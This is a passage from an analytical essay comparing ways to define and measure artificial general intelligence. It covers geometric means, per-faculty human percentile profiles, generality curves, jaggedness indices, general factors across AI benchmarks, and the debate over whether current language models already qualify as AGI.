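GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, would be 0%. It is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million to prevent this. The size of the floor matters a lot here, though he describes it as too small to affect the scores. A floor of one in a thousand would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 31% and its final score to about 29%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to choose between the two floors.

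The measure is extremely sensitive to the weakest ability. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add three points to its ordinary average but would lift its geometric mean from 16% to 55%. The amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, with full marks on nine abilities and zero for memory storage, would score 90% by their method and about 38% by Fourati's.

Fourati tested his measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives the model than to its ordinary average of 58%. GPT-4 scored 6% on a hard reasoning test called BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to the 7% his measure gives it. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and a different benchmark would have matched a different rule. For example, GPT-5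 scored 70.8% on a set of spatial reasoning tasks that Khoja and Hiscott describe, where people averaged 88.9%, and that result would favour the ordinary average.

Fourati also cites the positive correlations between people's test scores as a sign that abilities support one another. But those correlations don't show that a mind that lacks one ability must be weak in the others.

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, known in the medical literature as H.M., could form almost no new long-term memories of facts or events. His IQ stayed above average, and he could hold a conversation and solve crosswords, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. His case supports both sides, because an ordinary average would describe his intelligence fairly well, while Fourati's measure would come closer to describing his independence.

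The two measures still give the same answer about which systems are AGI, because AGIₚ is 100% for every value of *p* if every ability has full marks and below 100% if any ability falls short. Fourati and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about whether GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI or a quarter of the way.

### Above the median on every faculty

Burnell and colleagues report a profile instead of a total. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, compares a system with people on each of ten faculties separately. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on all eight. They leave speed off the list because it depends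 on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They would measure it separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it a tenth of their total.

The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability but also to learn how a system will do in real situations. Those situations call on knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only as adults and through schooling.

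They describe three possible profiles.

- **Below the median on at least one faculty.** The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- **Above the median on all ten.** The system matches at least half the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** The system matches almost anyone in the sample.

In the model with a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten abilities. The other ten are below the median on at least one, a profile that Burnell and colleagues associate with significant weaknesses. That description is far too harsh for most of them. Someone at the 45th percentile for attention and above the median on everything else gets the same label as the invented machine, whose learning is at the 2nd percentile.

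An above-median system matches at least half the sample on each faculty taken separately, but it need not match half the sample on every faculty at once. For example, a machine exactly at the median on all ten faculties beats someone on every faculty only if that person is below the median on all ten. Those people also make up one person in eleven, and everyone else is better than the machine on at least one faculty.

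| Machine's percentile on all ten | People at least as good on all ten | People it beats on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 9% | 9% |
| 90th | 0.16% | 60% |
| 99th | about 0.001% | 93% |

The phrase "almost anyone" is therefore about right for a machine at the 99th percentile, though around 7% of people would still beat it on at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a machine to equal the best score in the sample on every faculty, but a single unusual participant can set that score, which makes its uncertainty hard to estimate.

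The one-in-eleven figure assumes that the faculties correlate at about 0.5, but nobody has measured how these ten correlate. Leaving out people with less schooling makes the people in the sample more alike and probably weakens the correlations, which would lower the share. The two composite faculties also overlap with the other eight, which would raise it.

Many more ordinary people would meet a lower threshold. In the same model, about 31% of people are above the 25th percentile on all ten abilities, 75% are above the 5th, and 93% are above the 1st. Requiring every ability to be above the 5th percentile would therefore admit most people and still exclude the invented machine.

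The framework so far has no results for a real AI system, and the example profiles are hypothetical. When Burnell and colleagues announced it, they judged that good tests were scarcest for five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Even with good tests, evaluators must combine several task scores into one for each faculty, so the question of how to combine scores arises again there. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the task scores or using a statistical model that estimates ability from which items a system gets right, and they ask evaluators to report the uncertainty.

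### When the weakest score matters and when the strongest does

The best way to combine scores across tasks depends on what happens when a system fails. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) argues that a system's weakest performance matters more when a single failure can be catastrophic, and its strongest matters more when a single success is enough.

His example of a serious failure is a chatbot that contributes to a user's psychosis. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 10,000 and holds a million conversations a day, it makes about a hundred such mistakes daily, and excellent answers in the other conversations don't undo them.

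Scientific problems whose solutions are easy to check are the opposite case. Suppose a system has only a 2% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, but a computer can check every attempt in seconds. After 200 independent attempts, the chance that it has found at least one is 98%, and the 196 or so failures use only computing time.

Many jobs fall between these extremes because they consist of steps that must all go right. Coey uses the O-ring production model from economics, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, output is the product of the quality of every step. Suppose a job has ten steps. A machine does each of nine steps correctly 99% of the time but succeeds at the tenth only 10% of the time, while a person succeeds at each step 90% of the time.

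| Who does the work | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| The machine does everything | 9% |
| The person does everything | 35% |
| The machine does nine steps and the person does the tenth | 82% |
| The machine does five steps and the person does five, including the tenth | 56% |

The machine and the person both have an average success rate of 90%, but the person is almost four times as likely to finish the job. If an employer can separate the tenth step and give it to the person, the machine's uneven abilities become an advantage. The last row shows a messy job, in which the weak step is bundled with four others. Coey expects employers to reorganise jobs so that they are easier to divide, because doing so is profitable.

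The weakest step matters most in a system that must work alone, which supports Fourati and the rule that every faculty must pass. But that rule does not count most of the value of a system that works alongside people.

A rule based on the weakest ability also gives late warning. Suppose the invented machine improved by two standard deviations on everything. Only then would its learning reach the median, and the machine at least match the typical person on every ability. Its composite z-score would by then be about 3.7, higher than all but about one person in 9,000. Coey argues more generally that judging a very jagged system by its worst performance looks cautious but is closer to the opposite.

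The claims that AGI arrived in September 2026 instead gave more weight to the strongest results. AGI Society notes that neither Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, specified a definition or a test when making these claims. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra that month ranged from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. An average of these scores would mean little, because the tests differ in difficulty and the percentages do not show how the model ranks against people.

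Within days of those remarks, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Crediting Astra with the result would combine the best performances of two systems into one, much as the 100% human score on ARC-AGI combines those of many people.

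A system's particular strengths can matter long before it passes any general test. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can design and produce a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks. For these, the relevant scores are those for the few skills the task requires. Coey adds that a strength and a weakness together can make a system dangerous, such as being good at explaining biological weapons and bad at judging the intentions of the person asking. In an average, the skill in biology would raise the system's score and the poor judgment would barely lower it.

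## How being general differs from being equally good at everything

Averages, minimums and pass counts all mix how well a system performs with how evenly it performs. Researchers who want to measure breadth separately from level disagree about how to do it. Some look at which tasks a system fails, and others at how its profile of abilities compares with people's, how well it learns, or whether AI systems that do well on one test also do well on others.

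### Success plotted against difficulty

In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a measure of generality that works for a single agent, which can be any person, animal or program that attempts tasks. The general factor (*g*) cannot be applied to a single agent, because it exists only where the members of a group differ.

The method starts with a set of problems, each rated for difficulty. A graph plots the share of problems the agent solves at each difficulty, and the area under the curve is the agent's capability. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5.

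Generality depends on how sharply the curve falls. A fully general agent solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so its curve drops like a cliff. The more its successes and failures are mixed together, the less general it is. The amount of mixing is called the spread:

spread = √(capability × (2 × average difficulty of the solved problems − capability))

If the curve drops straight from complete success to complete failure, the difficulties of the solved problems are spaced evenly between zero and the agent's capability. Their average difficulty is then half the capability, and the spread is zero. Solving harder problems at the expense of easier ones raises the average difficulty and therefore the spread.

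Two invented agents, Steady and Patchy, face problems spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. Steady solves every problem up to 5 and none above. Patchy solves 80% of the problems up to 5 and 20% of the harder ones. Both have a capability of 5, which for Patchy is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5. Four fifths of Patchy's successes have an average difficulty of 2.5 and the rest average 7.5, so the average over all its successes is 3.5. Patchy's spread is therefore √(5 × (2 × 3.5 − 5)), or about 3.2, and Steady's is zero.

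Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so it is infinite for Steady. For comparisons between tests, Hernández-Orallo's team therefore also used a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1 and is zero for an agent that succeeds equally often at every difficulty.

| Invented agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
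| Patchy | 80% up to difficulty 5, 20% beyond | 5 | 3.2 | +0.6 |
| Random | half the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Upside-down | only problems harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |
| Modest | everything up to difficulty 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

On this measure, Modest is as general as an agent can be, even though it fails nine tenths of the problems. Likewise, a person who is well below average at everything can be as general as one who is well above average. *General intelligence*, an article on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, also warns that "general intelligence" and "roughly par-human intelligence" are separate concepts.

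Generality also makes an agent predictable. If Steady solves a problem of difficulty 4, its users know that it can solve all the easier ones. Patchy might solve a problem of difficulty 9 and then fail one of difficulty 2, so its users have to check everything.

### What people, animals and machines scored

Hernández-Orallo's team gave 496 people 23 mazes and asked them to find the route that collects the most dots. Their normalised generality averaged 0.31, and 13% of them had a negative score because they did relatively better on the harder mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). On puzzles that ask for a missing letter in a series, 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some very hard series with such steps but failed easy ones that followed another pattern, so they were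 less general than most people.

In another comparison, people, macaques and six neural networks had to recognise distorted pictures of objects. People were the most capable and the most general. People and monkeys always scored above 60% on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks did. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 72 they had already met. Their success depended so little on the number of smells that most of the rats had low generality. On one set of tasks, though, the machines were more general than people.

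Each of these tests covered one kind of problem, so a high score shows consistency at, for example, mazes. A pocket calculator would score +1 on a test containing only sums that fit on its display. To measure generality across everything people do, researchers would need to put mazes, translation and cooking on one scale of difficulty.

The choice of difficulty scale can decide how general a system appears. Romero and colleagues built a scale on which a problem is harder if fewer people can solve it. This scale would favour people, because the average person's success falls as difficulty rises by construction. Almost nobody can multiply two 100-digit numbers without paper, so the scale rates that task as extremely hard. A computer that does it instantly but cannot fold a shirt therefore looks like the Upside-down agent. On a scale based on computing effort, the multiplication is easy and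 folding the shirt may well be hard, so the same computer would appear much more general.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues avoid needing a difficulty scale by comparing a system with people on each task. They convert each result into a z-score, cap it at 3 in either direction, and call the standard deviation of the capped scores the jaggedness index. The index is zero if a system has the same capped score on every task, however good or bad that score is.

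The cap matters because machines can be far better than people at some tasks. Suppose a system is exactly average on nine tasks and fifty standard deviations above average in arithmetic. Its index would be 15 without the cap and 0.9 with it. But the cap also hides differences between scores above it. If a system were measured on two tasks and was five standard deviations above average on one and twenty above on the other, its index would be zero.

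Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and the first ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics z-score | Puzzle z-score | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the gap between the z-scores. The index fell by 0.6 from one model to the next, which Morris and colleagues interpret as Gemini becoming smoother. Some of that fall comes from the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 marks in mathematics, so its successor had little room to improve there but a lot of room on the puzzles. Even a model with perfect marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, because its z-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57.

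The index also mixes two human baselines, contest entrants and crowd-workers, which distorts it. If both models were compared with ordinary adults, they would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and the index would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Morris and colleagues offer the two tasks only as an illustration, and an index for a real system would need many more. The invented machine whose ten z-scores ranged from +2.5 for general knowledge to −2.0 for learning has an index of 1.31. Testing only its reading and mathematics, both at +2.0, would give an index of zero, while testing only its general knowledge and learning would give 2.25.

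Even with a good list of tasks, the index doesn't distinguish scores above the human average from scores below it. A machine that is average on nine tasks and far above people on the tenth has the same index as one that is average on nine and equally far below on the tenth. The first can do whatever an average person can, while the second has a serious gap. That gap matters far more than the first machine's extra strength when deciding whether a system is general, so the index is most useful alongside the system's lowest scores.

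### How jagged people are

Morris and colleagues point out that people's abilities are uneven too, and the one-factor model gives a measure of how uneven. In this model, a person's *g* raises or lowers all their abilities together, so the unevenness comes only from the specific part of each ability.

If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between a person's two z-scores has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The index is half that difference, so its average square is 0.25 and its root-mean-square value is 0.5. With ten abilities, the average square is 0.5 × 9/10 = 0.45 and the root-mean-square value is about 0.67.

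The invented machine's unevenness index of 1.31 is about twice the typical human value for ten abilities, and about one person in 13,000 would be as uneven. On two abilities, about one person in 380 would have an index as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about one in 14 would have one as high as Gemini 3 Pro's. The figures for Gemini are very rough because the baselines don't match. Still, a system can be somewhat uneven and be like a person. A machine equally good at all ten abilities would have an index of zero, which hardly any person has.

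Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubts that anything could be equally good at everything. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports her view that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor at long-term planning. Her objection works against uniform competence but has less force against breadth, since the same child still learns to talk, climb and bargain.

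*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI's reliability will become more even across tasks as it improves. It compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are the points where the system is reliable. Suppose the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons would shrink the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the distance over the longer ones. The bridge would be safer everywhere but just as uneven relative to its new average gap.

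Whether a model's abilities become more even depends on which ones developers improve. If they improve only the weakest, the abilities become more even. Developers do sometimes target known weaknesses, which may be part of why Gemini 3 Pro did so much better on the puzzles.

### Famous proofs and household chores

By late 2026, AI was far better than almost everyone at some tasks and unreliable at others that most people find easy. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859.

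Also in November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The company had language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

The proofs and the robot results come from different systems, so together they describe the field better than they describe any one model. But abilities are also uneven within one model family. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the hardest FrontierMath problems, on which most adults would score zero.

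The robot result is hard to compare with human performance. An adult who can clear a table has had decades of practice with their own body, but might do badly if they had to steer a robot by typing commands. The kind of command matters too. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, language models controlled several kinds of robot through interfaces that ranged from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. A fair human baseline would have people use the same interface. A definition of AGI that covers only non-physical tasks, like the one in *Levels of AGI*, would exclude the robot result altogether.

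Ability is less uneven in ordinary office work, but a new version of a model can still improve on average while getting worse at something. On a test of long projects, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at analysis than GPT-5.6 Sol but worse at presentation, where Sol still ranked first.

### Generality as the ability to learn

Both the difficulty curve and the jaggedness index describe what a system can do at the moment of testing, but many researchers think generality is about what it could learn to do. In 2019 Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Gignac and Szodorai, who quote the definition, add that Chollet's measure accounts for what the system started with, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are. Suppose two programs play chess equally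 well, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the one that needed 200 games is far more intelligent, provided its developers did not build more chess knowledge into it.

*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives similar advice about judging generality: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." In its example, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her three routes, but Beth can get anywhere. A test covering only those three routes would rank Alice first.

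On this view, generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't even play checkers. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players, was more general because it also broke records in chess and learned Atari video games, but it couldn't have gone to the shop to buy milk. People are more general still, but not perfectly general. *General intelligence* points out that we learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, although calculus is much easier in an objective sense.

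The supplement acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality, because nobody knows how to count environments and challenges. The difficulty curve is one attempt, and in principle researchers could apply it to learning by rating tasks by how hard they are to learn. Hernández-Orallo's team suggested something similar as a programme for later research.

Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only a small part of human intelligence. The version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model they cite has 17 broad abilities, one of which is learning efficiency. They give the example of inspection time, which is how long a person needs to see two lines on a screen to judge which is longer. A typical adult needs about 45 milliseconds. The task involves almost no knowledge or learning, yet people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about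 −0.5 between time and score.

Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a new goal, which separates it from skill that comes from practice. In one experiment, a student could repeat back 82 digits after about 250 hours of training, whereas a typical adult manages about seven. Another study found that training people on digits did not improve their memory for letters. Gignac and Szodorai think many AI test scores similarly reflect practice, because developers often train systems on questions like those in the test.

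Henry Molaison's amnesia is a difficult case for definitions of general intelligence based on lasting learning, because he would not meet them. He would still meet Gignac and Szodorai's definition, since he could handle new problems.

Current AI also performs differently on the two kinds of learning. On ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen, wrote them down as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This is rapid learning within a single session. To test learning from repeated experience, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, again and again. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported "little evidence of AI learning from experience" in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so the result may be out of date.

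### Do AI test scores share a general factor?

Gignac and Szodorai define AGI as the variance that AI systems' test scores have in common, and they reject definitions based on human level. In people, this shared variance, called the general factor, appears at every level of ability. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. A population of machines can therefore have a general factor without being as clever as people, just as a population of dogs can.

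Researchers can test this by giving many AI systems the same set of tests. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and others analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They identified three related factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Later analyses mostly found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that this factor explained 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found 75%, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which used fewer models, found 90%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it explained about half.

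| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| People, for comparison | | | 35–50% |

These percentages come from different methods and tests, but AI scores seem to rise and fall together at least as much as people's do. One reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores correlate when the models compared were released years apart. Similarly, shoe size would correlate strongly with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests and warned that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up.

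Krakauer removed the effect of release date by measuring how far each model's score was above or below the trend for its date. The share fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of the pattern. Similar training data and similar tests could explain some of the rest. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor achievement rather than AGI, partly because all their tests were verbal and they would expect true AGI to show up across both verbal and spatial tests.

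Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. Using four tests, he found that the largest component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. But the later group contained only four models, and random numbers for four models on four tests would give a largest component of around 60%, so the 64% is hardly any evidence of a change. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm one. When he pooled all the models, the largest component still explained more than 90% of the variance on the same four tests.

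A strong general factor could have different causes. Epoch AI distinguishes two possible worlds, which would produce much the same test scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that do many things and developers pay to improve each ability.

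Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of its data. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out multi-step tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and by Epoch AI's account the gains did not carry over to advanced mathematics without separate investment. The component was only borderline significant, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

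A general factor among machines also need not resemble the one among people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten AI models three tests that psychologists use on patients, and compared them with 11 people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain any. People scored 90% from memory and 98% when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was their main difficulty. The models always had the full record, but several scored close to zero on the hardest version with pictures. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 63% to 99% when the researchers added a text description that gave no new information. A set of pattern puzzles was easier for people as pictures and for the models as text.

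Defining AGI by shared variance also has a problem that better data would not solve. Shared variance describes a population, so no single system can have it or lack it. Adding a hundred copies of a chess program to the sample would change the general factor without changing what any other system can do. A buyer can't tell from the factor alone whether a particular system can learn an unfamiliar job, and would also need that system's own scores.

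## Arguments for and against requiring more than average ability

Two people can agree on everything a system can and can't do and still disagree about whether an AGI has to match an ordinary adult, the best specialists or no particular group of people. They disagree partly about what "general" means and partly about what a machine's behaviour can prove.

### The exclusion argument

The October 2025 LessWrong essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the simplest argument against a high standard, using three premises.

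- Human beings, most of them people of ordinary ability, are the standard examples of general intelligence.
- A definition has to include the standard examples of the thing it defines.
- A definition that demands everything any human can do excludes almost everyone, and perhaps everyone, since nobody has world-class ability in all respects.
- Therefore that definition is wrong.

The essay also objects that people present AGI as a human-level milestone, then call it distant because today's models fall short of a level that almost no human reaches. It suggests using "superintelligence" for systems that match the smartest humans, and warns that people who keep answering "it's not AGI" may fail to notice how fast the systems are improving.

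This argument refutes the best-human standard for general intelligence, but it may prove more than its author intended. The author wants a definition to include "at least the average human, and arguably most humans", but the premises also apply to people below the average. Someone at the 30th percentile on every test, or even the 10th, holds conversations, plans their week and learns new jobs, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. If a definition that excludes such people is wrong, then so is a rule that requires the median on every ability, which excludes ten people in eleven in the model with one general factor.

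Dropping the requirement of above-average ability doesn't show that a below-average machine is generally intelligent, because it leaves open what would be enough. Healthy people nearly always have a wide range of abilities to some degree, so a person at the 30th percentile in vocabulary can also recognise a sister's voice on a bad phone line and find their way round a new supermarket. A program with the same vocabulary score may do nothing else. A mediocre score therefore doesn't disqualify a machine, but it is much weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person.

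The argument also fails when applied to one ability at a time. Blind people, deaf people and Henry Molaison, who was almost unable to form lasting memories after surgery, all had general intelligence, so by this reasoning a definition can't require sight, hearing or the ability to form lasting memories. Repeating this for other abilities would remove every requirement, and even a pocket calculator would qualify. But each of these people had almost all the other abilities. Their cases support only the rule that a definition shouldn't reject a combination of strengths and weaknesses that generally intelligent people actually have. Molaison's case doesn't support counting a machine as generally intelligent if it can't form lasting memories, sees badly and misreads people, because he had only the first of those problems.

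The author grades systems by adding a qualifier to "AGI." A "baby AGI" solves new problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average, and the author thought such systems already existed in October 2025. A "weak AGI" reasons as well as people do but may lack long-term memory or perception. A "strong AGI" can do everything the average person can do on a computer. A below-average system can therefore get an AGI label, but one that sounds like a beginner's version.

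### The case that AGI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) go further and conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. They are a philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists, one of whom is also a philosopher, all at the University of California San Diego.

They begin with four things that general intelligence does not require, which Erika Johnson summarises in an article for the university.

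- **Perfection.** Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality.
- **Universal mastery.** No individual can do every cognitive task.
- **Similarity to humans.** The human brain is only one way to build a mind.
- **Superintelligence.** A system need not exceed human abilities.

The points about perfection, mastery and superintelligence repeat the exclusion argument, since each relies on the fact that generally intelligent people don't meet the requirement. The point about similarity needs separate support, because every human has a human brain. Chen and colleagues support it by arguing that we would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence.

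We infer whether other people understand from their conversation, behaviour and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, which they name after the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. (In a version of that test in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real humans to be.) The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make.

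They argue that the models of early 2026 met the first two tiers, and conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". AI has since contributed to mathematical results that belong in the third tier.

Chen and colleagues argue that a system need not be superior to qualify as a general intelligence, though they do not argue that a weak system qualifies. They also argue that current models are superior to most people at many things. Their four non-requirements answer people who point to the models' gaps. Their tiers of evidence support the claim that current models qualify, and most of the critics dispute that evidence.

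### What the critics dispute

In comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story accuses Chen and colleagues of changing their definition of AGI partway through their argument. They start from a common definition, by which an AGI can perform nearly every cognitive task "that a human can do", and then dismiss the idea that AGI needs a body as a bias in favour of humans. Story replies that their own definition already refers to humans, and that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. The alien in their example, which communicates by radio, may be intelligent, but it can't do those tasks and so doesn't have AGI as they define it. Will Conner adds in the same discussion that most people would agree that the alien is intelligent, but the question was whether it is *generally* intelligent.

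The best answer to Story is to exclude physical tasks explicitly, as *Levels of AGI* does. This makes the argument consistent, but its conclusion then applies only to a chosen list of tasks. The argument's opening phrase, "a human", is also as ambiguous as "a man" in Simon's forecast, and only a later remark about individual humans shows that it means a single person.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a second criticism in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*. They hold that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that test scores are poor evidence of it. Tests isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train their systems on the tests or similar material. The chatbot Eugene Goostman is said to have "passed" a Turing test by exploiting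 gullible judges. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell whether photographs contained people, even photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the pigeons could reason abstractly.

Their most relevant evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models still gave confident answers. A test that records only the verdict would miss this difference, which matters a lot to anyone who relies on the answer.

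Other parts of their reply are weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but a generally intelligent system could have a small economic effect if it were expensive or firms were slow to adopt it. They also explain AI's solutions to open mathematical problems as fast recombination of known techniques on problems that were sometimes obscure. That was a reasonable view of a few Erdős problems, but the Riemann hypothesis was one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra's success in games it had never seen also weakens the claim that models fail in new situations. Their complaint that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set up and correct their work has held up better. In July 2026 Epoch AI still found little sign that models learned from playing a board game repeatedly.

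Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the claim about AGI, but their reply does not require a machine to be better than the average person. Most adults meet their standard, since ordinary people cope with new situations, know roughly when they are unsure and keep their goals from one week to the next. Their dispute with Chen and colleagues is therefore about breadth and reliability, and hardly at all about level of ability.

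In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour. He argues that a program consisting of an enormous table, with a sensible reply to every message anyone could type, would pass any conversation test, but nobody would call it intelligent, because only the people who wrote the table were. In his view, when we infer that a stranger is intelligent, we rely on what the stranger says and also on knowing that the stranger is a human being with a human brain. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not once you know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

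The usual reply is that such a lookup table could not exist. With 30 keyboard characters there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin grants this but considers it irrelevant, because the example shows only that good output and intelligence are different things. He is right that they differ, but the table's size still affects what we can infer from good output. A system that fits in a data centre and gives good answers to questions nobody has asked before can't be looking them up, so it must be doing something more compact and more general. The table doesn't help decide whether that should be called intelligence, which is the question at issue.

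*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*, gives another reason to treat people and machines differently. Scientists don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, but they know how language models work because people designed them to predict the next piece of text using statistics. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain the models' output, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation.

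Taken literally, this makes intelligence depend on our not understanding how it works, so people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. The mechanism also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Someone can know that a model predicts text without knowing how it found a proof, just as they can know the chemistry of neurons without knowing why a chess player sacrificed her bishop. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

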